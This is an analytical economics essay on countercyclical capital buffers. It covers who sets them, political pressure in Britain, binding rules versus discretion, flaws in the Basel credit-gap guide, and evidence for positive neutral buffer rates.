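Edge and Liang came to a similar result from another direction. In a later version of their work, *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2020), they asked which of 55 countries had a CCyB rate above zero between 2015 and early 2019, allowing for credit growth, economic conditions and the cost of bank rescues in the last crisis. They estimated these probabilities for an otherwise average country:

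| Who sets the buffer | Probability that the rate is above zero |
|---|---|
| A committee or finance ministry (or a committee formally advises) | 45–50% |
| A central bank (or a central bank formally advises) | 14–18% |
| A bank regulator | 13% |

Strong committees, which have a legal basis, a chair, a vote and some power to act, were three times as likely as the weakest ones to coincide with an active buffer (21 percent against 7 percent). Among strong committees, the probability was 50 percent for those with two agencies but only 12 percent for those with five. This fits the idea that officials act less when responsibility is spread among many agencies, although large committees may simply find it harder to agree.

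Countries where ministers or committees made the decision used the buffer about three times as often as others. This is hard to explain if political pressure is the main obstacle, because finance ministers face voters and should be the most reluctant to tighten. Edge and Liang suggest that a body with a new job must set up a regular process for reviewing risks and account for its decisions, while an existing bank regulator is more likely to add the buffer to its usual work on individual banks. In support of this, they found that strong committees had no effect on the capital surcharges for the largest banks, where international rules leave less room for discretion.

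Another possible explanation is that countries hit hard in 2008 wanted both a strong committee and a high buffer. Edge and Liang tried to allow for this by using the cost of rescuing banks, which is an imperfect measure of a country's determination. The numbers are also very small, since only 14 countries used the buffer. Governments set the rate in four countries and committees in two, France and the United Kingdom. The British committee is part of the Bank of England, so it could equally count as a success for central banks.

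Ministers may also have had little to fear from the CCyB, which adds very little to the cost of bank loans and which few voters have heard of. A finance ministry that is happy to raise the CCyB might behave quite differently with mortgage limits, the tools for which Müller found an effect of elections. Edge and Liang also measured only whether a country used the CCyB, not whether it was right to use it.

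An earlier study, by Lim and colleagues in 2013, points the other way. It found that authorities responded faster to credit growth where the central bank had a stronger role. The study covered 39 countries, mostly emerging economies, and used institutional arrangements from 2011, before many of the committees existed.

I would not conclude from all this that independence is useless.

 Keeping ministers away from the decision does little good, though, if nobody else clearly has the job of making it.

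### Britain in 2025 and 2026

Recent British policy shows how hard it is to identify pressure even when most of the documents are public. The government wants faster growth, and in 2025 and 2026 the Financial Policy Committee loosened or proposed to loosen several rules.

In 2025 the Bank of England relaxed the mortgage limit and cut its benchmark for bank capital. In July 2026 it set out plans for "broad reform" of the capital rules while warning of growing economic risks, as Norman reported in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* (2026).

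On 28 October 2026 HM Treasury wrote to the governor of the Bank of England that it looked forward to the committee delivering its reforms "as quickly as possible" and expected more proposals, particularly on overlapping capital requirements for lending within the UK. Twenty-nine days later the committee published proposals that included lower minimum requirements for that lending. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) put the total reduction for major banks at around half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets in normal times. The Bank estimated that its wider reforms could release £175 billion of extra lending capacity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026).

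In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the committee gave technical reasons for the 2025 cut. Banks' assets had become less risky on the official measure, and some banks had become less important to the system. New international rules due in January 2027 would also measure risk better, so supervisors could remove some of the capital that made up for poor measurement. LBC's *Bank of England to loosen post-financial crisis capital rules for banks* (2025) reported that the committee also hoped banks would feel more confident about using their capital to lend.

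Danielsson and Macrae's argument supports a different reading of the same events. They expect macroprudential policy to give way to other aims except in an obvious emergency, and here the government asked for growth and the rules became looser. MLex's *Bank of England to ease bank capital requirements after landmark review* (2025) quotes the committee as saying that it had reviewed capital "from the perspective of the costs and benefits to growth". Banks also gain, because they can spend the released capital on dividends and share buybacks instead of loans.

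One of the technical reasons is also questionable. The Bank calculated that because average risk weights had fallen, the old benchmark already required about £60 billion less capital than it otherwise would have. This is fine if the assets are safer, but if the official measure is too optimistic, banks had already lost part of their cushion before the committee cut the benchmark.

But the sequence of events doesn't prove that the committee gave in. The Treasury's letter referred to overlaps that the review had already identified, so the Treasury may have been urging the committee to do what it was about to do anyway. The committee also kept the CCyB at 2 percent and warned against going much further. And it is legally required to consider growth. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), the committee must protect financial stability and, subject to that,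 support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment.

The mortgage limit deserves more suspicion than the capital rules, because it affects voters directly and is one of the tools for which Müller found an effect. The Treasury's letter also asked the committee to help with home ownership. A better test of the committee's independence will come when financial stability requires a tighter mortgage limit while the government still wants more people to own homes.

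### What might help

Under a duty to act or explain, one body recommends a measure, and the authority that controls the tool must either adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing. The duty is meant to make waiting as visible as tightening. An official who does nothing leaves a record that people can consult after a crisis, which gives officials who fear blame a reason to act.

The evidence for comply-or-explain powers is modest. Many of the strong committees in Edge and Liang's study had this power but could not set the buffer themselves. When Edge and Liang left out Britain and France, whose committees do set it, the estimated probability of an active buffer under a strong committee was still 18 percent, but the effect was only borderline statistically significant. The duty to explain also does little to constrain an authority that has an explanation ready. The British committee has explained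 each of its recent decisions at length, and people still disagree about whether those decisions were wise.

Publishing the right indicators could make it harder for authorities to excuse inaction. In Edge and Liang's data, the average credit-to-GDP gap was −7.9 points in countries that used the buffer and −6.3 in those that didn't. If authorities had been required to explain themselves only when the gap was high, most of those that did nothing would not have had to give a reason. Credit growth was much more closely related to what countries did. It would be safer to require an explanation for every decision, including a decision to leave the rate unchanged.

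Another proposal is to separate mandates, so that the body responsible for financial stability has no duty to promote growth or home ownership. It could not then cite growth as a reason to loosen rules, and a government that wanted looser rules would have to overrule it openly. There is also a case for separating macroprudential policy from setting interest rates. VoxEU's *Political challenges of the macroprudential agenda* warns that political fights over macroprudential policy could weaken a central bank's control of monetary policy.

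Limits on mortgages determine who can buy a home, so voters may reasonably object if unelected officials set them without having to consider home ownership. Müller cites the view of Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, that elected politicians should have some say. They could, for example, set the range for a mortgage limit and let the authority choose the level within it. This would give the authority some political backing when it tightens the limit, but it would still have to decide to tighten. Some critics would therefore rather replace its discretion with a binding rule.

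## Fixed rules and why they are called too crude

A binding rule sets the capital requirement by formula, without a new decision each time. Once the formula is law, a minister who wants the boom to continue has no official to pressure and would have to change the law. Under full discretion, the opposite extreme, the authority judges each case individually. Guided discretion falls between the two and starts from a published indicator.

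A rule can also allow exceptions. VoxEU's *Rules vs discretion in macroprudential policies*, a column by economists at the Bank of Italy, proposed a formula that would normally set the buffer. The authority could override it, but only rarely and with a public explanation.

The Basel framework is less binding than its formula suggests, because no authority has to adopt the rate that the buffer guide gives. The Basel Committee considered a strict rule in 2009. Repullo and Saurina (2011) recount in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* that the Committee rejected the idea because a strict rule would need indicators that never sent false signals, and "this level of confidence will not be possible".

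### The case for binding rules

The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz argued in Money and Banking's *Time-varying Capital Requirements* that discretionary capital requirements are unlikely to work. They shared the usual worries about knowledge and delay, and thought the politics would be even harder than for interest rates. Higher interest rates please savers, but almost nobody gains in the short run from higher capital requirements. An authority that raises them in a boom is also telling homeowners and bank shareholders that they are not as rich as they think. Banks that doubt future officials will raise requirements have a reason to take more risk now.

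Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's remedy was high capital requirements in good times and bad. The top slice would be a conservation buffer. A bank that lost part of it could keep operating, but would have to restrict dividends, share buybacks and pay until it had rebuilt the buffer. They compared this to cutting requirements automatically in bad times, without an official's decision. Regulators would also run stress tests, which estimate how each bank would cope with a severe downturn, partly to catch risks that banks had structured to avoid the ordinary capital rules. They admitted that stress tests reintroduce some discretion.

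Repullo and Saurina point out that a bank might lend less rather than accept the conservation buffer's automatic limits on its dividends and bonuses. The buffer would then do little for borrowers in a recession.

The argument also supports some rules better than others. Any rule that officials cannot easily change will help against political pressure. But if nobody can tell how far a boom has gone, a formula that raises capital requirements with the credit gap has the same problem as a regulator, because it needs the same information. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz avoided this problem by proposing a requirement that doesn't depend on how far the boom has gone.

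### Why a regulator might want to be bound

Jermann and Xiang (2025), in *Rules versus Discretion in Capital Regulation*, give a reason for commitment that involves neither elections nor lobbying, based on the fact that people leave money in their bank accounts for years. Suppose a bank has €100 of deposits that will stay and takes in another €10, and the extra risk of failure makes every euro on deposit worth one cent less. The bank must offer the new depositors 10 cents to compensate them, but the existing depositors lose €1 in total and get no compensation. Banks therefore borrow too much, and depositors who expect this demand better terms from the start. A capital requirement can reduce the problem.

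In the model, a bank's owners let it fail when their shares are worth less than nothing, and the value of the shares depends on how much the regulator will let the bank borrow in later years. If the owners believed a promise of some leeway next year, their shares would be worth more today and fewer banks would fail. But by next year the leeway can no longer prevent those failures and would only cost depositors money, so a regulator who is free to change course will withdraw it. The owners expect this, so the promise doesn't prevent any failures.

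An earlier version of the model, in *Dynamic Banking with Non-Maturing Deposits* (Jermann and Xiang, 2021), shows what difference commitment makes in the long run:

| | Capital ratio | Chance that a bank fails in a year | Deposits | Total value of the banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 26.5% | 9.5% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Regulator free to change course | 29.6% | 1.6% | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Regulator who can commit | 23.4% | 2.5% | 1.13 | 1.47 |

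The last two columns are in the model's own units, and the value includes the banks' worth to both depositors and owners. The capital ratios are high because the model values capital differently than banks' financial accounts do and assumes crisis-like conditions, so only the comparison between the rows matters.

In this model, a regulator who can commit requires less capital than one who cannot and accepts slightly more bank failures, because people value deposits and banks can safely offer more of them. Discretion therefore produces too much capital, whereas critics of political pressure expect it to produce too little. The model supports commitment, but not for the reason those critics give.

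After a severe one-year shock, a regulator who can commit loosens the requirement less at first than one who can't, but keeps it loose for longer. This fits the Basel Committee's advice to tell banks how long a release will last. The committed regulator is still following a plan that responds to events, rather than keeping the requirement fixed.

The size of the effect depends on whether depositors can choose when to withdraw. When Jermann and Xiang fixed the share of deposits that people withdraw each year, the two regulators chose almost the same capital ratios, 24.9 and 25.1 percent. Even so, the 2025 version concludes that capital regulation needs a systematic framework that limits regulators' discretion.

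### One formula for very different economies

The Basel formula uses the same smoothing parameter and the same thresholds of 2 and 10 percentage points in every country. A country where few people have bank accounts can therefore look as if it has a dangerous boom when its banks are only starting to reach ordinary households and firms, a process economists call financial deepening.

Suppose credit has stood at 30 percent of GDP for decades and then begins to rise by 3 points a year. After four years it has reached 42 percent, which is still very low by rich-country standards. The Basel trend changes slowly and will have reached only about 35 percent. The gap is then about 7 points, so the guide gives a buffer of roughly 1.6 percent.

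A supervisor who knows the country might see that the new borrowers are sound. But lenders can be careless when entering an unfamiliar market, so the formula's warning may be right for reasons it doesn't measure. A rule could allow for healthy growth by setting a higher threshold where credit starts from a low level, but whoever wrote it would have to judge how much of the growth was healthy.

After a long boom, the formula errs in the opposite direction. The boom raises the trend, so ordinary levels of credit look very low for years afterwards. Babić and Fahr (2019), in *Shelter from the storm*, report that in 2018 the gap was below the 2-point threshold in all but two euro area countries. Under a binding rule, banks in the countries below the threshold would have had no buffer, however quickly house prices there were rising.

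### A buffer that rises in a recession

A ratio of credit to output can rise because credit grows or because output shrinks. A country has private debt of €1,600 billion and annual GDP of €1,000 billion, so its ratio is 160 percent. If the trend is 154 percent, the gap is 6 points and the guide gives 1.25 percent. Then a recession cuts GDP by 5 percent:

| | Debt (€ billion) | GDP (€ billion) | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Guide |
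|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 1,600 | 1,000 | 160% | 154% | 6 | 1.25% |
| Debt unchanged | 1,600 | 950 | 168% | 155% | 13 | 2.5% |
| Borrowers repay 2% of all debt | 1,568 | 950 | 165% | 155% | 10 | 2.5% |

Borrowing has not increased, yet the suggested buffer has doubled just when banks are taking losses. For the buffer to stay at 1.25 percent, borrowers would have to pay off about 4.4 percent of all private debt in a year. Under a binding rule, banks that could not raise new capital would have to cut lending, which would make the recession worse.

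Repullo and Saurina looked for this pattern in seven countries between 1986 and 2009. They compared economic growth with the credit gap, and then with inflation-adjusted credit growth. A negative correlation between economic growth and the gap means that the formula tends to require more capital when the economy is weak.

| Country | Correlation of GDP growth with the credit gap | Correlation of GDP growth with credit growth |
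|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.58 | 0.62 |
| France | −0.42 | 0.62 |
| Spain | −0.29 | 0.67 |
| Italy | −0.22 | 0.30 |
| Japan | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| Germany | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| United States | 0.30 | 0.43 |

In 2009, during a deep recession, the gap in Britain was 29.9 points, almost three times the level at which the guide reaches its maximum. Repullo and Saurina concluded that the indicator fails the principle of "first, do no harm".

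The exact numbers are less certain than they look in the table. They depend on an almost straight trend fitted to all 24 years at once, which no authority could have done at the time. With a second measure of credit, the American correlation also changed from 0.30 to −0.23. Still, the British result was strong on both measures, and the arithmetic above doesn't depend on any sample.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accepted many criticisms of the gap but thought some critics misunderstood its role. The buffer is meant to protect banks when a credit boom ends, not to smooth every recession. Drehmann and colleagues had also found that signs of current stress, such as credit spreads, were better than the gap for deciding when to release the buffer. This is a good defence of the guide as the Basel Committee intended it, with an official deciding on the release. But a binding rule would need a second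 formula for the release, and credit spreads give so many false alarms that a formula based on them would sometimes leave banks without a buffer for a year for no good reason.

Repullo and Saurina also did not trust officials to release the capital buffer in a downturn. They expected a supervisor focused on individual banks to resist any cut, and even one focused on the whole system to cut too little, too late, for fear of alarming the markets. The British cut of March 2020 is a counterexample, although the banks had not caused that crisis.

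They preferred a binding rule based on economic growth. Ordinary capital requirements already tend to rise in recessions, because loans look riskier then. On Spanish data from 1987 to 2008, the requirement under the earlier Basel II rules would have ranged from 7.6 percent of loans in 2006 to 11.9 percent in 1993. They would multiply it by

μ = 2 × N(α × (g − average g) / σ)

Here g is GDP growth, σ is its standard deviation, α sets how strongly the rule responds, and N is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. At average growth, N is one half, so the multiplier is 1 and the requirement stays the same. If α were 0.1, a requirement of 8 percent would rise to about 8.6 percent when growth was one standard deviation above average, and fall to about 7.4 percent when growth was one standard deviation below.

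This rule loosens automatically in recessions, but it would miss a credit boom in an economy growing at its usual pace. American growth in the few years before 2007 was not far from its long-run average, so the rule would have required little extra capital from banks. Repullo and Saurina designed their rule for a different purpose than the credit gap, and it would not replace the gap as a warning of crises.

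### Lending outside the rule, and gaming inside it

The credit gap counts borrowing from all lenders, but the CCyB applies only to banks. If a rising buffer pushes some lending from banks to investment funds, total credit is no lower, so the gap stays high and the formula keeps raising banks' capital requirements, which pushes out more lending. Under a binding rule, this would continue until the buffer reached its maximum. An authority with discretion that noticed the shift could stop raising the buffer and use a tool that covers the funds, if it had one. Discretionary requirements also drive lending elsewhere, as Eichengreen's American examples show, so the advantage of discretion is only that the authority can respond.

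No single bank has much reason to manipulate a national credit ratio to game a published threshold, although VoxEU invokes Goodhart's law against rules in general. A bank with a tenth of a country's credit could cut its loans by 5 percent to hold the gap down. If credit is about 150 percent of GDP, this would lower the gap by 0.75 points and the buffer by less than a quarter of a percentage point, for its rivals as well as for itself. The guide also has no sudden jump at the threshold for banks to avoid, since a rise in the gap from 1.9 to 2.1 points takes the buffer from zero to about 0.03 percent.

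Banks have much more control over their own figures. In 2011 the European Banking Authority suddenly raised capital requirements for some of Europe's banks. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that these banks exploited discretion in how they calculated their capital, so part of the improvement was only on paper. Mosk (2021), in *Supranational rules, national discretion?*, argues that national authorities' leeway can undermine a European requirement. A formula that fixes the required percentage therefore does little unless someone also fixes what counts as capital and how each asset's risk is measured.

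### What twelve models agree on

If one formula doesn't suit every economy, another might work tolerably well in most of them. Hecker, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules*, looked for such a formula using twelve mathematical models of an economy with banks. The models differ in why bank capital matters. In some, banks can set their own prices, and in others lenders cannot easily check what borrowers do with the money.

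In every model, the rule was

requirement = normal requirement × (credit-to-output ratio / normal ratio)^φ

The exponent φ sets how sensitive the rule is. If φ is zero, the requirement never changes. The φ chosen for each model was the value between 0 and 10 that gave the lowest loss, a score that adds up the variability of the credit ratio, of output and of the requirement itself. The search was repeated with five sets of weights, which reflect how much the authority cares about each.

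The best φ was always 0 in one model and always 10, the highest value tested, in another. With equal weights, using the second model's value in the first made the loss about 79 times as large.

Hecker and colleagues then searched for the single φ with the lowest average loss across all twelve models. It was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the weights. If the normal requirement is 8 percent and credit rises from 150 to 165 percent of GDP, the requirement becomes 8.08 percent at φ = 0.1 and 8.31 percent at φ = 0.4. The Basel guide would add the full 2.5 points if the trend stayed at 150. When they repeated the search with smaller groups of models, the best φ was usually higher, so more uncertainty about the right model meant a weaker response to credit.

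In their summary for policymakers, Hecker, Jang and colleagues (2025) recommend a stronger rule than this, with 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of capital for each point of credit-to-GDP. The formula gives about 0.02 points at most, starting from a requirement of 8 percent and credit of 150 percent of GDP. At a gap of 10 points, the summary's figure would add 1 to 2 percentage points of capital, which isn't far below the Basel guide.

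Because the common rule is cautious, its total loss across all the models was between 6 and 41 percent higher than if each model had its own best rule. Hecker and colleagues consider this moderate, since economists who study interest rates treat anything up to 50 percent as satisfactory. But the rule did very badly in two models, both of two countries that share a currency. The loss was between 5 and 96 times its minimum in one and between 12 and 15 times in the other. These results barely affect the total because the losses in both models are small to begin with. A euro area authority that thought these models described its situation would have good reason to want a stronger rule.

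The rule is also mild partly because they assumed that an authority dislikes changing the requirement often. When they dropped this assumption, the best common rule became much more aggressive. They also solved the models with an approximation that works best near normal conditions, and left out models that need other methods. The buffer is mainly meant for banking crises, when conditions are far from normal.

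Even so, the results help to distinguish objections to rules in general from objections to sensitive rules. Under the Basel formula, a 2-point error in the trend changes the buffer by about 0.6 percent of risk-weighted assets whenever the gap is between the thresholds. Under the mild rule, the same error changes it by a few hundredths of a point. A constant requirement is unaffected by such errors. Most complaints about crudeness are therefore about rules that react strongly to one poor indicator. However, a rule that reacts weakly builds hardly any extra capital during a boom, so banks need enough capital before the boom starts.

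### Whether judgement did better in the euro area

In 2018, five euro area countries announced new CCyB rates, and Babić and Fahr compared them with the guide:

| Country | Rate announced | Rate from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Ireland | 1% | 0 |
| Lithuania | 1% | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0.25% | 0 |
| France | 0.25% | 0.5% |

Four of the five went above the guide. Ireland's central bank wanted to move early because the country's past financial cycles had been unusually large. It also noted that Irish banks already held enough spare capital to meet the new requirement. Lithuania's central bank estimated that its first step, a rise of half a percentage point in late 2017, might raise the cost of borrowing by 0.07 percentage points and slow annual credit growth by half a percentage point.

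The Irish and Lithuanian rates came into force in 2019, so both countries had a buffer to release when the pandemic arrived the next year. If they had followed the guide, they would have had none, so in that sense their judgement was better than the formula.

It is weaker evidence that they read the cycle well, because nobody raised a buffer in 2018 in anticipation of a pandemic, and any standing requirement would have been just as useful. Lithuania's policy was close to a standing requirement. Its central bank had decided to keep the buffer rate at about 1 percent whenever risks were moderate, because past downturns had cost its banks about 1 percent of risk-weighted assets on average.

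Most euro area countries used their discretion to keep the rate at zero. Until February 2019, only Slovakia and Lithuania had a rate above zero in force. The guide was also zero in most of the other countries, so one can't tell whether their authorities trusted the formula, judged the risks to be low or put off a decision. Lagaria (2021), in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union*, thought that inaction bias was widespread among EU countries before the pandemic.

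The formula looks much better in the years before 2008. Döme and Sigmund calculated that if European banks had followed the guide then, they would have built up enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising them. The Basel Committee chose its thresholds with that crisis in view, which makes the result look better than it should. The total can also mislead, because spare capital in one bank doesn't cover losses in another. Credit in Germany was 11 points below trend before the crisis, so the guide would have required no extra capital against German banks' domestic lending. But no such buffer existed at the time, and even a crude rule would probably have left many banks better prepared.

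These two periods suggest using the guide as a floor. An authority could set a rate above the formula's but not below it. In 2018 this would have allowed what Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovakia did, but required France to double its rate. The floor would offer no protection in countries where a past boom had pushed the trend too high. It would also rise in a recession as output fell, so the law would have to suspend it once the authority declared a release, and someone would still have to judge when to declare one.

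## Buffers held in normal times as an answer to ignorance

An authority can set a floor for the buffer that doesn't depend on the credit-to-GDP gap, instead of using the buffer guide as the floor. Under a positive neutral rate, banks hold some releasable capital whenever risks look ordinary, so the authority already has a buffer to release if an unforeseen shock arrives.

An authority that requires buffers in normal times accepts part of the knowledge objection, namely that it may miss a dangerous boom and that the next shock may have nothing to do with credit. It still has to recognise trouble once it has arrived, but that is much easier.

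### How the path of rates changes

The Basel Committee describes two versions of the policy. In one, the neutral rate is an early start on the buffer that the authority would have built anyway. In the other, the authority adds the neutral rate to that buffer, so the peak is higher. The rates in this table are illustrative:

| State of the economy | Waiting for a signal | Neutral rate, same peak | Neutral rate, higher peak |
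|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a crisis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary risk | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Risk rising above normal | 0.75% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| High risk | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Crisis | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a pandemic arrives while risk looks ordinary, an authority with a neutral rate of 1 percent can release €4 billion for the bank in the earlier example, which has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets. An authority that was waiting for a signal has nothing to release. If a crisis instead follows a long boom that both authorities recognised, the bank has the same buffer under either policy, but the neutral rate lets it build that buffer in smaller steps, which banks can more easily meet out of profits. According to ECB/ESRB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), most European countries with a neutral rate expect their buffer rate to peak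 at the same level as before they adopted the neutral rate.

A neutral rate also keeps a buffer in place when officials put off a decision, whereas an authority that waits for a signal has to act to get one. Estonia kept its CCyB at zero from 2016 until after the pandemic because debt had not persistently outgrown the economy. It now has a base rate of 1 percent, partly because it might detect the next build-up too late.

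### Which countries have adopted it

Britain adopted the first neutral rate in 2016. By November 2024 the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had one or were introducing one. The target rates ran from 0.5 percent in Greece to 2 percent in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland, and 11 of the 17 had chosen 1 percent. Authorities wanted more capital they could release in a crisis, and more freedom to build it early or use it against different kinds of shock. They also worried that uncertainty about systemic risk would lead them to set the buffer too low or too late.

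The ECB/ESRB survey covered 30 European countries and also found 17, but with a broader definition. It included Iceland, Portugal, Denmark and Norway, which were not on the Basel list. Denmark and Norway raise the buffer early without naming a neutral rate. Together the two lists contain 21 jurisdictions, and all the listed target rates were due to be in force by October 2026.

Some countries have since moved away from their neutral rates. RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reported that in June 2026 the Czech National Bank, whose neutral rate is 1 percent, raised its buffer by a quarter of a percentage point because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices. In October 2024, Hong Kong halved its rate to 0.5 percent, below its neutral rate, so that banks could do more to support the economy.

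The main reason European authorities gave for adopting or considering the policy was uncertainty about cyclical risk. Only two countries mentioned inaction bias, but this may understate its importance, since few authorities would volunteer that they tend to delay action.

Some countries do not present the policy as an admission of ignorance. Spain's central bank thinks it needs evidence of emerging risk to justify any buffer, so it avoids the term "neutral" and says the rate applies when cyclical risk is at a "standard" level, which it judges with 16 main indicators. Italy thought European law was unclear on whether the CCyB could cover shocks unrelated to credit, and it used a different tool, the systemic risk buffer, for the same purpose. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that it could set a rate above zero without excessive credit growth.

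### How authorities choose the rate

Many authorities run a stress test with a fairly mild downturn and set the buffer rate to cover the resulting losses. Others start from banks' past losses. Most combine several methods and then use their judgement.

The Dutch central bank relied mainly on past losses, setting the buffer in proportion to the peak accumulated loss, which is the most that a bank lost over any continuous stretch of quarters. A bank that loses €3 billion, loses €2 billion, earns €1 billion, loses €4 billion and then returns to profit has a peak accumulated loss of €8 billion. For Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, the total was €12 billion. A 2 percent buffer, for example, would cover that amount if the banks had €600 billion of risk-weighted assets. The central bank also wanted a buffer large enough to release in stages, and it considered how well its cuts to capital requirements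 had worked in March 2020.

For the three largest Dutch banks, the 2 percent CCyB mostly replaced an earlier requirement. Before the pandemic they had to meet a systemic risk buffer of 3 percent. The central bank removed it during 2020 and promised a 2 percent CCyB once the crisis had passed. It expected the banks' total requirements to end up about the same, but with much more of the capital releasable. The Bank of England also lowered other requirements to match when it doubled its neutral CCyB rate to 2 percent. Most countries did not offset the new buffer, so their banks had to hold more capital overall.

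In Britain, the 2 percent rate applies when indicators of financial vulnerability are close to their long-run average. The Bank of England has estimated that banks needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007, so a 2 percent rate would have supplied 40 to 57 percent of it. The authority would still have had to recognise the boom to add the rest.

But starting from 2 percent would have given the authority more time. To reach 3.5 percent from zero, raising the rate by half a point every six months, it would have had to begin in the summer of 2003. From 2 percent, it would have needed only three steps, which take two years including the notice period, so it could have waited until the summer of 2005. By then the gap had averaged nearly 3 points over the previous year, and the buffer guide had begun to rise. To reach 5 percent from 2 percent, it would still have had to begin in early 2004.

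### What the models suggest

*From losses to buffer*, by De Nora, Pereira and colleagues, estimated a neutral rate from the results of 318 euro area banks between 2005 and 2019. It separated falls in profit that could be explained by the credit cycle, the wider economy and each bank's own features from falls that hit all banks in the same year for other reasons. The neutral rate is meant to cover the second group. A rate of 1.1 percent would cover moderately bad outcomes, at the 25th percentile of bank profitability, and 1.8 percent would cover worse ones, at the 10th percentile. When the estimate included effects that were not statistically significant, these rates fell to 0.7 and 1.3 percent.

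Two other studies of the euro area used different methods. Herrera, Pirovano and Scalone (2025), in *From risk to buffer*, estimated that a rate of 1 to 1.5 percent would stop banks from making an ordinary shock worse. Muñoz and Smets (2024), in *The Positive Neutral Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, built a model in which banks can default and both banks and firms face limits on borrowing. In their model, the best neutral rate was 1.8 to 2.5 percent.

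Muñoz and Smets found that adjusting the countercyclical capital buffer over the cycle significantly raises welfare. The gains were larger in more volatile economies and where more firms borrow against property instead of earnings. They were largest when the authority built the buffer in response to expected rises in the margin on bank lending. This supports having a releasable buffer, but it doesn't show that the gains would be as large if the authority couldn't forecast those margins.

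De Nora and colleagues also examined what buffers countries would have had at the start of the pandemic with a neutral rate. Under their simple rules, a country builds the buffer when its banks are unusually profitable, profits are spread fairly evenly among them and markets are calm. It releases the buffer when banks make losses or markets come under severe stress. With a target neutral rate of 1.1 percent, every euro area country they studied except Cyprus and Greece would have had a buffer in early 2020. Without a neutral rate, their model would have produced low buffer rates at most.

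The design of the rules nearly guarantees this result, because they raise the buffer in calm, profitable years and so will usually have built one after several such years. De Nora and colleagues call the rules illustrative, and they chose the target using data up to 2019, which no authority could have done in 2015. Still, the exercise shows that a buffer could have been in place without anyone predicting a pandemic or finding a credit boom.

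### Whether released capital kept banks lending in 2020

European authorities had very little countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) to release. At the end of 2019, the CCyB averaged 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets across the EU, while all required bank buffers together came to 4 percent. When the pandemic began, relief measures freed about €140 billion of capital in the euro area, of which only €12 billion came from the CCyB, according to the ECB/ESRB.

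De Nora and colleagues cite two studies by Couaillier and co-authors. One found that the relief measures supported lending. The other found that banks with little capital above their required buffers increased lending less than other banks and reduced the measured riskiness of their assets more. Banks are allowed to dip into those buffers but seem reluctant to do so, probably because they would face limits on dividends and investors might take it as a sign of weakness.

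If banks avoid using a buffer until the authority releases it, even a large buffer does little to sustain lending before then. In its *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022), the Basel Committee gave this reluctance as a reason for having more capital that authorities can release. It was more cautious about the link between lending and spare capital, citing "some indications of a positive relationship".

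That caution is sensible, since banks close to their required buffers may have lent less because they were weaker or had weaker customers. Governments were also guaranteeing business loans and supporting incomes at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the lending was due to capital relief. Most of that relief came from measures other than the CCyB, so the studies are better evidence that spare capital helps than that releasing the CCyB does. Sweden had a larger buffer to release and cut its CCyB rate from 2.5 percent to zero in March 2020. The Swedish authority thought the cut had helped lending and adopted a neutral rate of 2 percent a year later.

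Few countries have released a buffer below its neutral rate, because most adopted the policy only after the pandemic. The Czech Republic cut its buffer in two steps to 0.5 percent in 2020, half its neutral rate, and kept the rest in case losses grew.

### What the buffer costs

A neutral rate imposes the cost of extra capital in most years, not just those when a signal prompts the authority to act. On the estimates cited earlier, another percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If a serious shock comes once in 20 years, a neutral rate of 1 percent costs 2 to 4 percent of one year's GDP per shock, and the buffer has to save at least that much to be worthwhile. It may well do so in a severe banking crisis, but the case for it is much less clear-cut than the case for acting on a good warning signal.

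The buffer costs less when it replaces an existing requirement, as in Britain, and when banks can build it gradually out of profits. In the ECB/ESRB survey, 15 countries named favourable conditions in the banking sector among the most important prerequisites for activating the buffer. Only seven of the 30 countries had used a model to compare the costs and benefits of a neutral rate.

The ECB's *Governing Council statement on macroprudential policies* (2026) asked national authorities to keep their existing buffers and reported no sign that capital requirements were holding back credit. This is some evidence that banks can hold the buffers without lending less when profits are good, as they were in 2026. It is weaker evidence of how the buffers would affect lending if profits were poor.

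### The judgements that remain

The authority still has to judge when risk is ordinary. The ECB/ESRB report describes such a period as one of sustainable credit growth, moderately rising asset prices and profitable banks. Sceptics would reply that nobody can tell which credit growth is sustainable, but a mistake does less damage than under the older approach. In the table above, an authority that starts early and mistakes high risk for ordinary risk has a buffer half a point too small, while one that waits for a signal and misses it has no buffer.

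Officials keep a lot of discretion over these buffers. Of the European authorities with a neutral rate, eight relied more on judgement than on quantitative rules when deciding to activate and build the buffer, seven gave the two equal weight, and only one relied mostly on rules. The size of the neutral rate also depends partly on how bad a shock officials think banks should be able to withstand, which they cannot decide from statistics alone.

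The authority must also decide when to release the buffer, mainly by looking for bank losses and tighter credit. Hong Kong's cut shows that an authority can go below the neutral rate without a banking crisis, to encourage lending. The cut may have been right, but a government that wants faster growth could ask for one at any time.

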